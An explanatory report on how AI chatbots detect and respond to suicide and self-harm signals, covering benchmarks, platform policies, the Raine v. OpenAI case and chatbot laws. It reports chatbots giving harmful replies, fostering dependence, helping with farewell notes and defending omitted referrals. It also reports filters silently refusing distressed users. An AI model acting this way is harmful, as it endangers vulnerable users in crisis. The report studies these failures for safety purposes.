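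Tests built around known hints of self-harm may overstate how well a detector handles new ones. Mila's guardrail, for example, caught about 89% of handcrafted cases with indirect or coded language, but those cases contained only codes the testers had thought of.

It can also be hard to say when a hint becomes a signal. In only 55% of 264 unsafe conversations in *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, the system's first flag fell on the turn psychologists had chosen. The researchers attribute this partly to the choice of turn being subjective. A test that scores whole conversations still counts a late flag as a success, even though the person may have closed the app by then.

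### Sudden calm

"It's all okay now. It was good talking to you" could be a farewell from someone who has decided to die, or a goodbye after a pleasant evening. The instructions for Ash's judge list calm certainty about ending things, relief at the thought of not being here, and goodbyes that sound final as possible warning signs. They also include a warning that the detector had sometimes reacted to harmless messages such as "Byee".

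The only way to tell these apart is to look at what came before, and sometimes even that isn't enough. Stamatis and colleagues don't report separate results for calm messages, so the audit doesn't show whether these instructions help.

### Fiction, metaphor and other people

Role play is a normal use of AI companions, so a user might write, "My knight doesn't want to see another winter." This would be passive ideation if the user were speaking for themselves. Moore and colleagues revised their instructions many times to help the language model separate role play from sincere statements, and still warn that it makes mistakes. A user's relationship to a story can also change. One of the study's 19 participants spent a long time writing a screenplay with a chatbot and developed romantic feelings for a character. A rule that ignores everything written as fiction would miss users who express their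 own thoughts through a character.

Metaphor causes both false alarms and missed signals. Flagging "this job is killing me" is a false alarm, but reading a real disclosure as exaggeration was the most common mistake in Qadir and colleagues' study of private Instagram messages. *Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media* describes a system in which a language model judges separately whether a text expresses suicidal intent and whether it is metaphorical. Separate judgments are more useful than a single score because a metaphor such as "I'm drowning and I don't want to come up" may also be a disclosure.

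Talk about someone else is probably easier to classify if the detector has enough context. In the Instagram study, context helped more with such talk than with disclosures. A false alarm may also be useful, because someone who writes "my brother says he can't go on" may need a helpline number even though they are not disclosing suicidal thoughts of their own.

### Slang, dialect and other languages

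Slang changes faster than training data is updated. The mental health professionals who advised Tan and colleagues described abbreviations and sound-alike phrases that young people in Singapore use for suicide and self-harm. A detector also has to recognise harmless local terms. Many of the collected messages mention "CB", short for "circuit breaker", Singapore's name for its 2020 stay-at-home order. The source texts skew towards 2019 and 2020, so even this new collection may lack current slang.

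The evidence on dialect comes from related tasks, not self-harm detection. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews research in which models trained on hate-speech data were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive. In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025), emotion models predicted more anger and less joy in tweets from Los Angeles neighbourhoods with more African American residents. The correlations were modest (0.27 for anger and −0.10 for joy), and differences between neighbourhoods could have other causes. Still, a self-harm detector that relies on emotion scores could inherit such a bias. It might flag some users too often, or miss their distress because it classifies sadness as anger.

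An operator should measure recall and false positive rates separately for each dialect and language. A single figure for all users could hide a serious failure in a small group, just as overall accuracy hides missed severe cases.

*Large Language Models for Mental Health* (2026), which covers six languages including Arabic, Bengali and Thai, describes languages other than English as underexplored. Moore and colleagues excluded non-English logs from their study. In *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls*, several Arabic and multilingual encoders labelled all or nearly all calls as at-risk. Their recall was close to 100%, but around two-thirds of their flags were wrong. Translating the calls into English could preserve performance, which may allow services to use existing English models. The translation finding comes from one set of Levantine Arabic calls, and translation may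 lose hints that depend on local idiom.

### Would a larger language model help?

Larger language models make some of these errors less often, especially those caused by misreading context. Ash's conversational model correctly interpreted the private code and caught nearly all of the confirmed signals that its classifier had missed. The best models available in December 2026 are newer than the ones in these studies and probably make fewer mistakes of this kind.

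But language models still make errors, and querying the same model again doesn't necessarily correct them. Of the 576 September conversations that Ash's judge flagged at least once, it flagged 318 in only one or two of its four runs. Karnam and Joshi found that adjusting the number of queries to the uncertainty of each case cut false positives by 40% compared with a fixed number of votes, but didn't reduce missed signals. Repetition can average out random errors, but it won't help when the model consistently misreads a message.

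People also disagree about the right answer, and a better model can't resolve that. Tan and colleagues had three peer-support workers and three clinicians label the same 30 messages for intent, purpose and the best response. Within each group, two people's sets of labels overlapped by only about half on average. In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026), two raters agreed fairly well on the category of a message (kappa of 0.79) but less on whether crisis resources were needed (0.59). Switching from one rater's labels to the other's changed a language model's measured miss rate by almost 10 percentage points. A difference of that size between two detectors may therefore reflect whose labels the test used.

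Language models helped write the indirectly worded posts used to test the two-stage voting system, and another language model may detect the hints in those posts more easily than hints written by a real person.

### What text cannot show

Some people never mention their suicidal thoughts to a chatbot. The psychologists in the Ash audit saw only the conversations, so they would have classified such a person as not at risk, and so would the judge. A recall of 100% means that the judge found every signal the psychologists identified, not that it found everyone at risk.

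When a single message leaves the situation unclear, a chatbot can ask a follow-up question, which a passive detector can't. The professionals who advised Tan and colleagues stressed the value of doing so. In tests, five language models nearly always offered support when the reference labels called for it, but they asked for clarification in only 60% to 83% of the cases where they should have.

The answer may not be reliable either. The instructions tell Ash's judge to treat an explicit denial of intent as strong evidence of safety, but also warn that denial can coexist with real risk. Someone who fears that the app will alert a relative has a reason to deny intent.

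Text also rarely shows what happens after a chat ends. The Ash audit mainly measured whether the app provided crisis resources, not whether anyone used them or was safe the next day. In one of the three conversations counted as failures, the user said at the end that they felt much better, while users in any of the 77 counted as successes could have ignored the resources.

In Moore and colleagues' study, one of the 19 participants died by suicide while messaging a chatbot. Most logs don't record what happened to the person. They end when the person stops writing, and don't show whether that person went to sleep, called a friend or was in danger.

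## What happens after a flag

A detector only produces a score. The operator decides what response the score triggers, from a banner the user can ignore to a call to the police. The table lists the main responses, roughly from least to most intrusive.

| Response | Usual trigger | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Helpline banner | A flag from a classifier | Claude.ai |
| Changed or blocked reply | The chatbot's training, or a classifier that checks replies | ChatGPT, Gemini |
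| Switch to another model | Signs of acute distress | ChatGPT |
| Break reminder | A very long session | ChatGPT |
| Chat limit or ended session | Number of turns, time spent or the user's age | Bing in 2023, Character.AI |
| Human review | A flag for a serious concern | ChatGPT |
| Notice to a parent or trusted contact | A reviewer's confirmation | ChatGPT, Meta's parental alerts |
| Emergency services | Danger to a child whose parents can't be reached | Possible on ChatGPT |

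Break reminders and most chat limits don't depend on a detector, so they reach people whose signals classifiers missed, as well as many people who are fine.

### Helpline banners

The banner on Claude.ai shows helplines for the user's country, and fiction about suicide can also trigger it. Anthropic gets the helplines from ThroughLine, which has a verified network of services in more than 170 countries, so a user in Britain sees the Samaritans and one in Japan sees Life Link. According to Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, users can dismiss the banner without affecting their account, and the company sends nothing from the conversation to the helplines.

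After a banner appears, it won't appear again for about two hours. This spares users repeated warnings, which matters because false alarms tend to cluster on the same people. But a more serious message sent during that time may get no banner. The woman in the invented example wrote about Saturday a few minutes after her first banner, so under this rule she would not have seen a second one even if the detector had caught the message. An operator could make an exception when a new flag is more serious than the last, but only if its detector can distinguish a plan from a passive wish.

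Anthropic also offers a digital safety plan from Koko, a nonprofit that builds free mental health tools. In about five minutes, the user writes down their own warning signs, what helps them cope, whom they can contact and how to make their surroundings safer. This goes further than telling someone to call 988, the US crisis line, which Saltz and Leibowicz point out is not a safety plan. Clinicians normally write such plans with the patient, but here the user works alone. Anthropic says the plan is best made when someone feels steadier and that anyone in crisis should contact a helpline. A banner that appears when someone is most distressed is therefore not ideally timed to offer a plan, though the user can return to it later.

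### Changing the reply or the model

A flag can also change what the chatbot writes. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to withhold self-harm instructions, acknowledge the person's feelings and point them to help. Separate classifiers check the replies and block those that go against this training, with stronger protections for minors and people who haven't logged in.

Companies differ in how far they continue a conversation after a signal. Saltz and Leibowicz compared public policies as of February 2026. ChatGPT's approach included grounding exercises, in which the user names things they can see, touch and hear. When a prompt seemed very likely to concern self-harm, Google's Gemini redirected the user to crisis resources instead of continuing the conversation. Meta let developers who build on its Llama models decide whether to block harmful replies with Llama Guard.

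OpenAI can also move a flagged conversation to a different model. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), it announced that conversations with signs of acute distress would go to a reasoning model, which works through the context at length before answering, whichever model the user had picked. OpenAI argued that reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently. By October 2025, it was rerouting sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones.

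Outside evidence gives less support to the idea that longer reasoning helps. *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) tested models on simulated conversations about suicide, self-harm and other risks, and found that higher reasoning settings brought no average improvement. Rerouting may still help, because it may also move the conversation from an older model to a better one. But for someone attached to a particular companion, a switch could change the familiar voice just after they have disclosed something painful.

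### Breaks, limits and ended chats

ChatGPT suggests a break during very long sessions, but the user can continue. Microsoft set a stricter limit in February 2023, capping conversations with its new Bing chatbot at 5 turns per session and 50 per day, because long sessions could confuse the underlying model, which had produced some strange and hostile replies. After the fifth turn, the user had to start a new conversation without the earlier turns as context. Microsoft began raising the cap within days.

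Microsoft's cap on conversation length, which was not designed for suicidal users, would have had mixed effects on them. Starting a new conversation removes any drift in the chatbot's replies, but it also removes the earlier messages that make a message like "Saturday, probably" alarming.

Character.AI's limits depend on age. In October 2025 the company announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November. Until then, minors had a daily limit, which started at two hours and was due to shrink. Because the rule doesn't depend on detecting distress, it also covers teenagers whose distress a classifier might miss. But it can still miss teenagers who pass for adults, and a teenager who had relied on one character for months lost access to that character even if the conversations were helping.

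A chatbot can also end a conversation itself. Anthropic gave some Claude models this ability in August 2025, as a last resort against persistently abusive users. Anthropic instructed the models not to use it when someone might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others.

### Telling another person

ChatGPT can send parental alerts only if the parent's and teenager's accounts are linked, which happens when one of them invites the other. When the system detects a possible serious concern about self-harm, a small trained team reviews it. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* says that the company contacts the parents if the reviewers see signs of acute distress. HLTH's *OpenAI Introduces Parental Controls With Mental Health Notifications* (2025) reports that the alert goes out by email, text message and push notification unless the parents have opted out, and that OpenAI expects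 some false alarms but would rather alert parents than stay silent. The message links to support resources, according to OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT*.

Trusted Contact, the opt-in feature for adults, also has to be set up in advance. The person a user names has a week to accept the invitation, and the feature doesn't work until they do.

The weakness is that users have to set up the feature before they need it. *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports that the feature is hard to locate and that a person in crisis may have difficulty setting it up. A user who found it during a crisis might also wait days for a friend to accept.

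NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) shows why an operator might want such a feature. A 29-year-old woman who later died confided her suicidal thoughts to a chatbot, but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. But an opt-in feature has limits, since someone who has decided not to tell her parents or her best friend may not name any of them as a contact.

Emergency services are the last resort, and companies have mostly avoided calling them. In August 2025 OpenAI said that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy, though it might do so when someone threatened another person. But MindSite News' *OpenAI launches parental safety controls for ChatGPT after a teen’s death* reports that, under the parental controls, the company might contact law enforcement if a child is in danger and it can't reach the parents. In early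 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company escalating self-harm cases to the police.

Sending police to a user after a flag can be dangerous, especially for minority groups that face more violence from officers. Some people also avoid helplines because they fear being held in a psychiatric hospital. If users learned that a chatbot might call the police, some would probably stop telling it about suicidal thoughts. The detector would then find fewer signals, and the operator could mistake the drop in flags for an improvement.

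### How well general chatbots reply

For most users, the model's reply is the main response to a signal, because they get a reply whether or not the detector raises a flag. Replies improved rapidly in the companies' own tests from 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 86% in Anthropic's multi-turn scenarios, up from 56% for Opus 4.1.

Anthropic also tested whether a model can recover a conversation that has already gone wrong. It had newer models continue real conversations, shared by users as feedback, in which older Claude models had sometimes replied badly. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 73% and Opus 4.1 36%. An operator that switches models mid-conversation gives the new model a similar task, so the model's score on fresh conversations isn't enough to justify the switch.

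OpenAI reported in October 2025 that an updated GPT-5 complied with the company's rules in 91% of difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, up from 77% for the previous version. Clinicians who compared 630 answers found 52% fewer undesirable ones from the updated model than from the older GPT-4o. OpenAI chose the conversations because they were hard, so these figures don't measure how often the models fail in ordinary use. The clinicians also agreed with each other in only 71% to 77% of cases across all the mental health topics they rated. The 91% score came from an automated grader and measures compliance with OpenAI's rules, on which qualified people would often disagree.

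Later tests cover many companies' models at once. In K-Bench, published in September 2026, a language model played 200 patients in conversations of up to 20 turns, and an automated judge scored 125 configurations of 33 models from 0 to 100. The average score was 99.8 for clinical judgement and 79.9 for exploring the risk, which means finding out what the person is thinking of doing and what might protect them. Scores for exploring the risk ranged from 22.1 to 93.1.

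Exploration matters because a chatbot that never asks about a plan may never learn that the user has one. It is also harder to grade, as the judge matched the clinicians' consensus on every item about clinical judgement but on only 87% of those about exploration. Vowels and colleagues call their synthetic patients realistic because the patients' language resembled that in 50 real chatbot conversations. None of those conversations involved risk, so the comparison doesn't show that the simulated suicidal patients talk like real ones.

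*AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026), a TIME report, summarised new research as showing that chatbots are good at spotting distress but often fail to refer users to resources. The research appears to be a benchmark that the data company Scale AI published the same month. The benchmark's results are less stark than the headline.

For *DistressBench*, Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026) had clinicians and crisis counsellors write the user's side of 718 conversations, with a checklist of what a good reply to each should contain. They ran 25 models through each conversation three times. In 35.3% of the cases where a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it still missed at least one step about getting help. For example, it could suggest seeking support in general terms when the checklist called for a particular crisis service.

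The researchers then examined 200 of these incomplete responses:

| What the response offered | Share of the 200 | Implied share of all recognised crises |
|---|---|---|
| A route to human help in the final reply | 82% | 29% |
| No route in the final reply | 18% | 6% |
| No route at any point in the conversation | 5.5% | 2% |

The last row is a subset of the row above it, so when a model had fully recognised the crisis, about 1 final reply in 16 gave the user no way to reach a person. That is a serious failure for anyone it happens to, but the rate is far below one in three. The calculation leaves out the conversations in which the model did not meet every criterion for recognition, which were about a third of the total. Some of those users may also have received no referral.

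The models did best on criteria that called for restraint. The median model met 98.2% of the weighted criteria for not moralising, but only 46.0% of those for de-escalation, such as helping the user get through the next hour. The best model reached 74.6% on de-escalation. It also wrote the longest replies, with a median of 747 words compared with 320 across all models, and correcting for length moved it from first place overall to seventh. A long reply has more chances to meet the criteria, but may be too much for someone in acute distress to read.

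Rein and colleagues also asked 22 of the models to choose between their own reply and one that met a criterion they had missed. The models could usually identify the complete reply when given the criterion, but without it they tended to prefer their own. In 39.4% of cases where their own reply lacked resources, the models explicitly defended the omission in their written reasons. This suggests that much of the shortfall isn't due to a lack of ability. The models may have learned a different standard for when a referral is helpful and when it is intrusive, and the test can't show which standard is better for patients.

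A study by UL Research Institutes and Sentio University found a different problem in an open model, OLMo-2-32b. Forty-three therapists and trainees played clients who disclosed seven risk factors one after another, including a past suicide attempt and hopelessness. They coded the model's 829 replies. Sentio University's *An AI Chatbot Withdrew as Users Disclosed More Suicide Risk* reports that the model nearly always expressed empathy and encouraged the client to reach out to someone. But it named a specific resource in only 41% of replies and invited the client to keep talking in 14%. Such an invitation was about one-sixth as likely after the seventh disclosure as after the first.

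A user could easily take this for polite dismissal. But the effect may not be general, since the study covers one fairly small model from 2025 and only five of the 5,040 possible orders of the seven disclosures. The model also improved in one respect, acknowledging the risk more often as the disclosures added up.

In the summer of 2026 the nonprofit Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations with dozens of models. OpenAI and Anthropic gave it anonymised patterns from real chats to make the simulated users more lifelike. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that the leading models were far less likely than earlier ones to openly encourage suicide. Most were still too willing to help with farewell notes or fiction about suicide when the user's distress should have been clear.

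Transluce found that chatbots increasingly combine helpful and harmful behaviour in the same reply. For example, a chatbot may suggest a helpline and then write the user's suicide note. A test or operator dashboard that counted only referrals would score this reply as a success.

### How companion platforms reply

Most of these tests query a model directly, without the character settings and other features that a companion app adds. Liao and colleagues tested the products themselves between May and July 2026. They ran 120 conversations on each platform, with simulated users who were either thinking about suicide or already planning it. The table gives the share of conversations with at least five instances of harmful behaviour and the average number of instances at each stage, for the platforms where the study reports all three figures.

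| Platform | Five or more harmful instances | Average, thinking | Average, planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, therapist character | 92.5% | 12.2 | 17.9 |
| Character.AI, best-friend character | 85.0% | 10.6 | 21.2 |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% | 8.9 | 15.1 |
| Replika | 76.7% | 6.0 | 18.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% | 3.0 | 1.3 |

GPT-5.5's replies became more careful when the user disclosed a plan, while replies from the companion apps and Grok became more harmful, with the average tripling on Replika. On the first measure, the therapist character did worse than a third Character.AI character, which the team set up as a bully (86.7%). The therapist label did not make the replies safer, though it may lead users to expect professional care.

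Grok, a general assistant, had as many harmful instances per conversation as the companion app Replika, so the two categories don't separate cleanly. Without Grok, the general assistants' average would fall from 5.0 to about 2.7. Claude Sonnet 5 had the smallest share of conversations with five or more harmful instances (10.0%), but 46.7% of its conversations had at least one.

Grok also recognised the risk in 85.0% of conversations, so recognition alone didn't prevent harm. The groups differed even more in crisis referrals, where Liao and colleagues put coverage at 5.4% for companion apps and 82.9% for general assistants. They graded the chatbots' turns, so these figures may not count referrals that an app shows outside the conversation. Character.AI, for example, said in 2024 that it had added a pop-up that directs users to a lifeline when they type certain phrases.

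One language model, GPT-5.4, graded all the conversations. It may respond more strongly to the explicit language of the planning stage, which would exaggerate the rise in harm at that stage, but not the fall for GPT-5.5. The same company made both models, so GPT-5.4 may also favor the kinds of replies GPT-5.5 gives.

A second test seems at first to contradict these results for Replika. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Juneja and Lomidze, 2026) tested the app with simulated users who had depression, eating disorders and other problems. Overall, 15.2% of its replies were harmful, compared with 6.2% in the scenarios about passive suicidal ideation and self-harm and none in the scenario about active suicidal ideation.

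The percentages imply only about 32 replies per scenario, so even if none were harmful, the true rate of harmful replies could be as high as 9%. Juneja and Lomidze also graded each reply only as harmful or not, while Liao and colleagues looked for nine kinds of harmful behaviour, including acting as a substitute for professional care. A reply can also be harmless without being helpful. Of all Replika's replies, 90.9% supported or mirrored the user, and only 3.3% redirected them.

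Replika did much worse when the signal was less obvious. In the scenario about a depressed user withdrawing from other people, 46.9% of replies were harmful. One read, "You don't need anyone else. I'm here for you." A filter for explicit suicidal language would miss this, although feeling cut off from others is a warning sign. A repeat of the whole test on Character.AI found that 35.7% of replies were harmful, again mostly because the chatbot agreed with the user when it should have objected.

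### The flags in the Raine complaint

*Raine v. OpenAI* is a lawsuit about detection that allegedly led to no effective action. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued that August. According to their complaint, OpenAI's systems tracked the conversations in real time and recorded the following:

| Alleged count | Number |
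|---|---|
| Mentions of suicide by Adam | 213 |
| Mentions of suicide by ChatGPT | 1,275 |
| Messages flagged for self-harm content | 377 |
| Flagged with more than 50% confidence | 181 |
| Flagged with more than 90% confidence | 23 |

The complaint also alleges that flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025, and that no safeguard ended the conversations or alerted his parents.

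These numbers are the family's allegations. If they are accurate, the operator seems to have lacked a rule that connected repeated flags to a stronger response, and the threshold was not the main problem. Even if the operator had ignored everything below 90%, it would have had 23 occasions to act on one account. The weekly counts would also have shown the rise without the more elaborate methods for following a conversation.

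The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's moderation tool missed a signal, giving a risk score of 0% to the last image Adam sent, which showed preparations for his death. A system that took the earlier flags into account might have treated that image differently.

OpenAI denied responsibility in its answer to the suit and said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. Both accounts could be true, since the chatbot may have repeated the same referral without the company ever taking stronger measures. On the day the family sued, OpenAI published a post acknowledging that parts of the model's safety training may degrade in long conversations. In the post's example, ChatGPT might point to a helpline when someone first mentions suicide but, after many more messages, give an answer that goes against its safeguards.

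OpenAI introduced parental alerts and Trusted Contact after this case. In principle, they add the missing step, but an alert still depends on a linked account and on a reviewer receiving the flag and reading it in time.

### Whether referrals and limits change what people do

Almost all of the evidence so far shows whether the software displayed a helpline number but not whether anyone called it. Anthropic tells users that crisis counselling reduces distress, and research supports this, but a banner can help in this way only if someone uses it to contact a counsellor.

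The best direct test is a randomised trial that Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock published in 2019. It took place on a peer-support app then run by Koko, the nonprofit behind the safety plan that Anthropic now offers. A classifier identified posts by people who seemed to be in crisis. Some received the app's usual referral to crisis services, while others also received a short automated exchange about whatever was keeping them from using the referral.

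Only about one in five said they were very likely to use the referral. Common reasons for hesitating were that they just wanted to chat or that their thoughts were too intense. Among those who answered a follow-up question hours later, people who had received the extra exchange were 23% more likely to report having used a crisis service. The size of the effect is uncertain because fewer than half answered and the trial relied on self-reports. The trial also didn't measure whether anyone was safer. Still, the results suggest that many people aren't persuaded by a referral alone and that briefly responding to their objections can help.

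Saltz and Leibowicz cite research showing that a warm handoff, in which a clinician connects an adolescent with depression or anxiety directly to the next service, works significantly better than an electronic referral. A chatbot could imitate parts of this, for example by asking what worries the user about calling, explaining that helplines usually keep conversations confidential, and staying in the conversation while the user decides. Repeating the helpline's number doesn't address a user's fear that the helpline will send the police.

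Chat limits have even less evidence behind them. Microsoft introduced its cap to fix bad replies, and Character.AI introduced its rule for minors without a comparison group. OpenAI introduced break reminders together with a better model and wider access to helplines, then reported that undesirable replies about suicide and self-harm had fallen by an estimated 65%. That figure measures only the replies, not whether anybody took a break, slept or talked to a friend instead.

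In a convincing study, an operator would randomly assign similar flagged conversations to different banners or follow-up questions and later ask users what they did. Operators already run such experiments on ordinary features. Experiments on flagged conversations would require consent, clinical oversight and a minimum level of help for everyone, but operators could compare two reasonable ways of offering a helpline without withholding it from anyone.

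### Whether to interrupt

The main argument for interrupting is that in long conversations, a chatbot has more chances to give a dangerous reply and its safeguards can weaken. If a companion app is helping someone plan their death, as some did in the simulated conversations, it is better to stop the conversation than continue it. A pause could also give an impulse time to pass, though none of the tests here measured that.

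Saltz and Leibowicz argue that a system that could help but cuts off the conversation is effectively abandoning someone in crisis, and that this may itself be a harm. The user may have turned to the chatbot because no one else was awake, or because they would not speak to a helpline. By some of the counts they cite, more than half of people with mental health conditions never seek treatment. An abrupt ending could also teach someone that honesty makes people leave, a risk the Sentio researchers raise even about a chatbot that only stops inviting the user to say more.

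Automatic cut-offs can also stop the wrong conversations. In DistressBench, one model returned nothing in 7.5% of conversations, apparently because of a content filter. This happened in 34.2% of conversations in which the user's state was escalating but in only 0.8% of those about planning a suicide.

The operator can avoid much of this conflict by blocking harmful replies while keeping the conversation open. If a reply would help with a plan, the operator can replace it with one that names the danger, asks whether the person is safe right now, and offers a specific way to reach someone. In the invented example, the woman would still get an answer, but no help with her plans for Saturday, and the next message could ask who might stay with her while her sister is away.

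Continuing the conversation after a flag helps only if the model's replies are better than a fixed message. If a platform's model tends to encourage suicidal users once they disclose a plan, keeping the conversation open prolongs the danger. A short fixed message with a helpline and a person to contact is probably safer until the operator can deploy a better model.

Time limits need a separate rule because they can take effect at any point, including a minute after a disclosure. An operator could suspend the limit after a recent flag and pass the conversation to its most reliable model. It could also warn the user before the limit takes effect and use the last few turns to agree on what the user will do that night. For a user who spends every evening with an AI companion instead of other people, the better time for a limit is an evening when nothing has gone wrong and they still have someone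 to call.

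## What the law requires and what detection costs in privacy

Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 243 has barred companies from offering an AI companion in the state unless they have a protocol on suicide and self-harm. The law sets no minimum recall or maximum false positive rate, so two operators with very different detectors could both comply.

### California's SB 243

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several interactions. The bill exempts customer-service bots, some video game characters and stand-alone voice assistants. The definition can include chatbots that aren't sold as companions, and Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, expect it to cover some general-purpose chatbots.

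| Duty | Applies to |
|---|---|
| Keep a protocol to prevent suicide and self-harm content, including a crisis referral when a user expresses suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm | All users |
| Publish details of the protocol online | All operators |
| Remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human | Users the operator knows are minors |
| Report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention | All operators, from 1 July 2027 |
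| Use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation" | All operators |

The referral depends on what the user "expresses". The woman's message about not waking up probably qualifies, although the law doesn't define suicidal ideation. Her message about Saturday expresses a plan only when read together with the earlier one, and the law doesn't specify whether an operator has to read them together. The law also doesn't require a separate classifier, so a chatbot that reliably gives a helpline number in its replies might be enough.

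Anyone injured by a violation of SB 243 can sue for an injunction, legal fees, and the greater of their actual damages or $1,000 per violation. It isn't clear whether a single missed message is a violation if the operator otherwise follows its protocol. Still, operators have a reason to set low thresholds, because a missed signal could lead to a lawsuit under SB 243 and a needless banner almost certainly could not. Low thresholds do little harm as long as a flag triggers only a banner.

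### Adam's Law

On 10 September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a second law, SB 1119, named after Adam Raine. It deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors, including the reminder to take a break every three hours, and replaces them with much longer ones that start on 1 July 2027. But the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) gives no later date for the deletion, so California may have no rule about break reminders for the first half of that year.

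Under the new law, any operator that admits children must give them timely support and a clear referral to a crisis service. If the operator determines that there is a "credible and imminent threat" of suicide or self-harm, it must also give the child a direct connection to a crisis line, notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's (unless that would put the child in serious danger), or do both. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that operators will have to alert parents, but the law allows them to choose the crisis line instead. They must notify a parent, where practicable, once they know that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations.

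A detector that only sorts messages by whether they contain a self-harm signal can't identify a credible and imminent threat. The operator also needs either a human reviewer or a detector that distinguishes levels of risk, which the encoders in the MHDash study failed to do.

Other parts of the law affect detection indirectly. By default, a child can chat for at most one hour at a time and two hours a day, and the chatbot can't use earlier conversations in later ones. There is an exception for information needed for the child's safety, so an operator could apparently still carry a note about a suicidal disclosure into the next chat. Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support, which would cover Replika's "You don't need anyone else".

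Independent auditors will check whether operators comply, though their reports to the state's attorney general stay confidential. SB 243 does not require audits. Legislators removed an audit requirement from that bill before passing it, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*.

### Other states and Congress

By September 2026, twelve states had passed companion-chatbot laws, according to Tobey, Carr and Atleson's *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (2026). All twelve require operators to detect expressions of suicidal ideation or self-harm and refer the user to help. The laws differ in what else counts as a trigger and in what the operator must do next.

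| State | In force | Particular features of the crisis rule |
|---|---|---|
| New York | Yes | "Reasonable efforts" to detect and address self-harm |
| California | Yes | "Evidence-based methods" for measuring ideation |
| Hawaii | Yes | "Evidence-based methods" for measuring ideation |
| Colorado, Georgia | From 2027 | Escalation for repeated or severe signs |
| Oregon | From 2027 | Covers intent, and requires further intervention if the user continues after a referral |
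| Connecticut | From 2027 | "Clinical best practices and expertise" in the response |
| Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Rhode Island, Washington | From 2027 | Detection and referral |

Rules about expression apply to what the user wrote, but rules about intent usually require a detector to infer what the user means to do. Clinical best practice mostly governs the response, so an operator could have a weak detector and still respond well to the signals it catches.

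Oregon's rule for users who continue after a referral is the most useful addition. It addresses the failure alleged in *Raine v. OpenAI*, that hundreds of flags led to nothing stronger than the same advice.

Specialists disagree about what these laws contain. Tobey and colleagues write that only Hawaii's law has anything comparable to the phrase "clinical best practices and expertise" in Oregon's. They overlook the "evidence-based" clause in SB 243. Hanson, in *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, an article for the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, finds the clinical phrase in Connecticut's law. Hanson also lists New Hampshire among the states where users can sue, though it isn't one of the twelve.

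New York has since passed a second law, which covers minors and takes effect on 1 January 2027. LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* reports that the law bans 12 categories of unsafe chatbot features, including encouragement of self-harm, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. More laws may follow, as Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states. Pennsylvania's House passed a chatbot bill in September over a senior Republican's objection that it was invasive, according to the Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *House passes kids’ chatbot safety bill but gets pushback on invasiveness* (2026).

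In late October, the states were still acting without a federal law. Senators have introduced several bills about children and chatbots, including the SAFE KIDS Act (Ripon Advance, *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis*, 2026) and a proposal to ban chatbots from encouraging minors to self-harm (News 12, *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots*, 2026). A Senate committee has approved four child-safety proposals, some of which deal with chatbots. According to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*, they are expected to clash with a package that the House has passed and that several senators consider too weak.

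### China's measures

China's draft rules went further than any of these American laws. The Cyberspace Administration of China published them in December 2025 for services that simulate human personality and interact emotionally with users. CTILS's *China's Initiative to Regulate Anthropomorphic AI* (2026), an analysis by the law firm King & Wood Mallesons, describes three levels of intervention. The draft required providers to intervene when a user showed extreme emotion or signs of addiction. If providers identified a high risk to the user's life or health, they had to offer reassurance and professional help. If a user explicitly stated an intent to commit suicide or self-harm, a human operator had to take over the conversation and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact.

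Having people take over conversations from the AI would require a very large staff at a large service. If a person spent 30 minutes with each of the estimated 1.5 million ChatGPT users a week who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, the work would take 750,000 hours a week, or nearly 19,000 full-time staff, before counting false alarms. A smaller service would need fewer people, but they would have to be trained and able to join a conversation within minutes at any hour. A slower response would leave users waiting just after they said they wanted to die.

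The final measures took effect on 15 July 2026. *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (Chen, 2026) lists bans on content that glorifies or encourages suicide or self-harm, on emotional manipulation, and on accommodating users so much that they become dependent. A World Internet Conference summary describes similar bans. Neither account covers how providers have responded to the rules, and neither mentions a human takeover. Both are short and focus on prohibitions, so the second omission is weak evidence that regulators dropped the takeover requirement.

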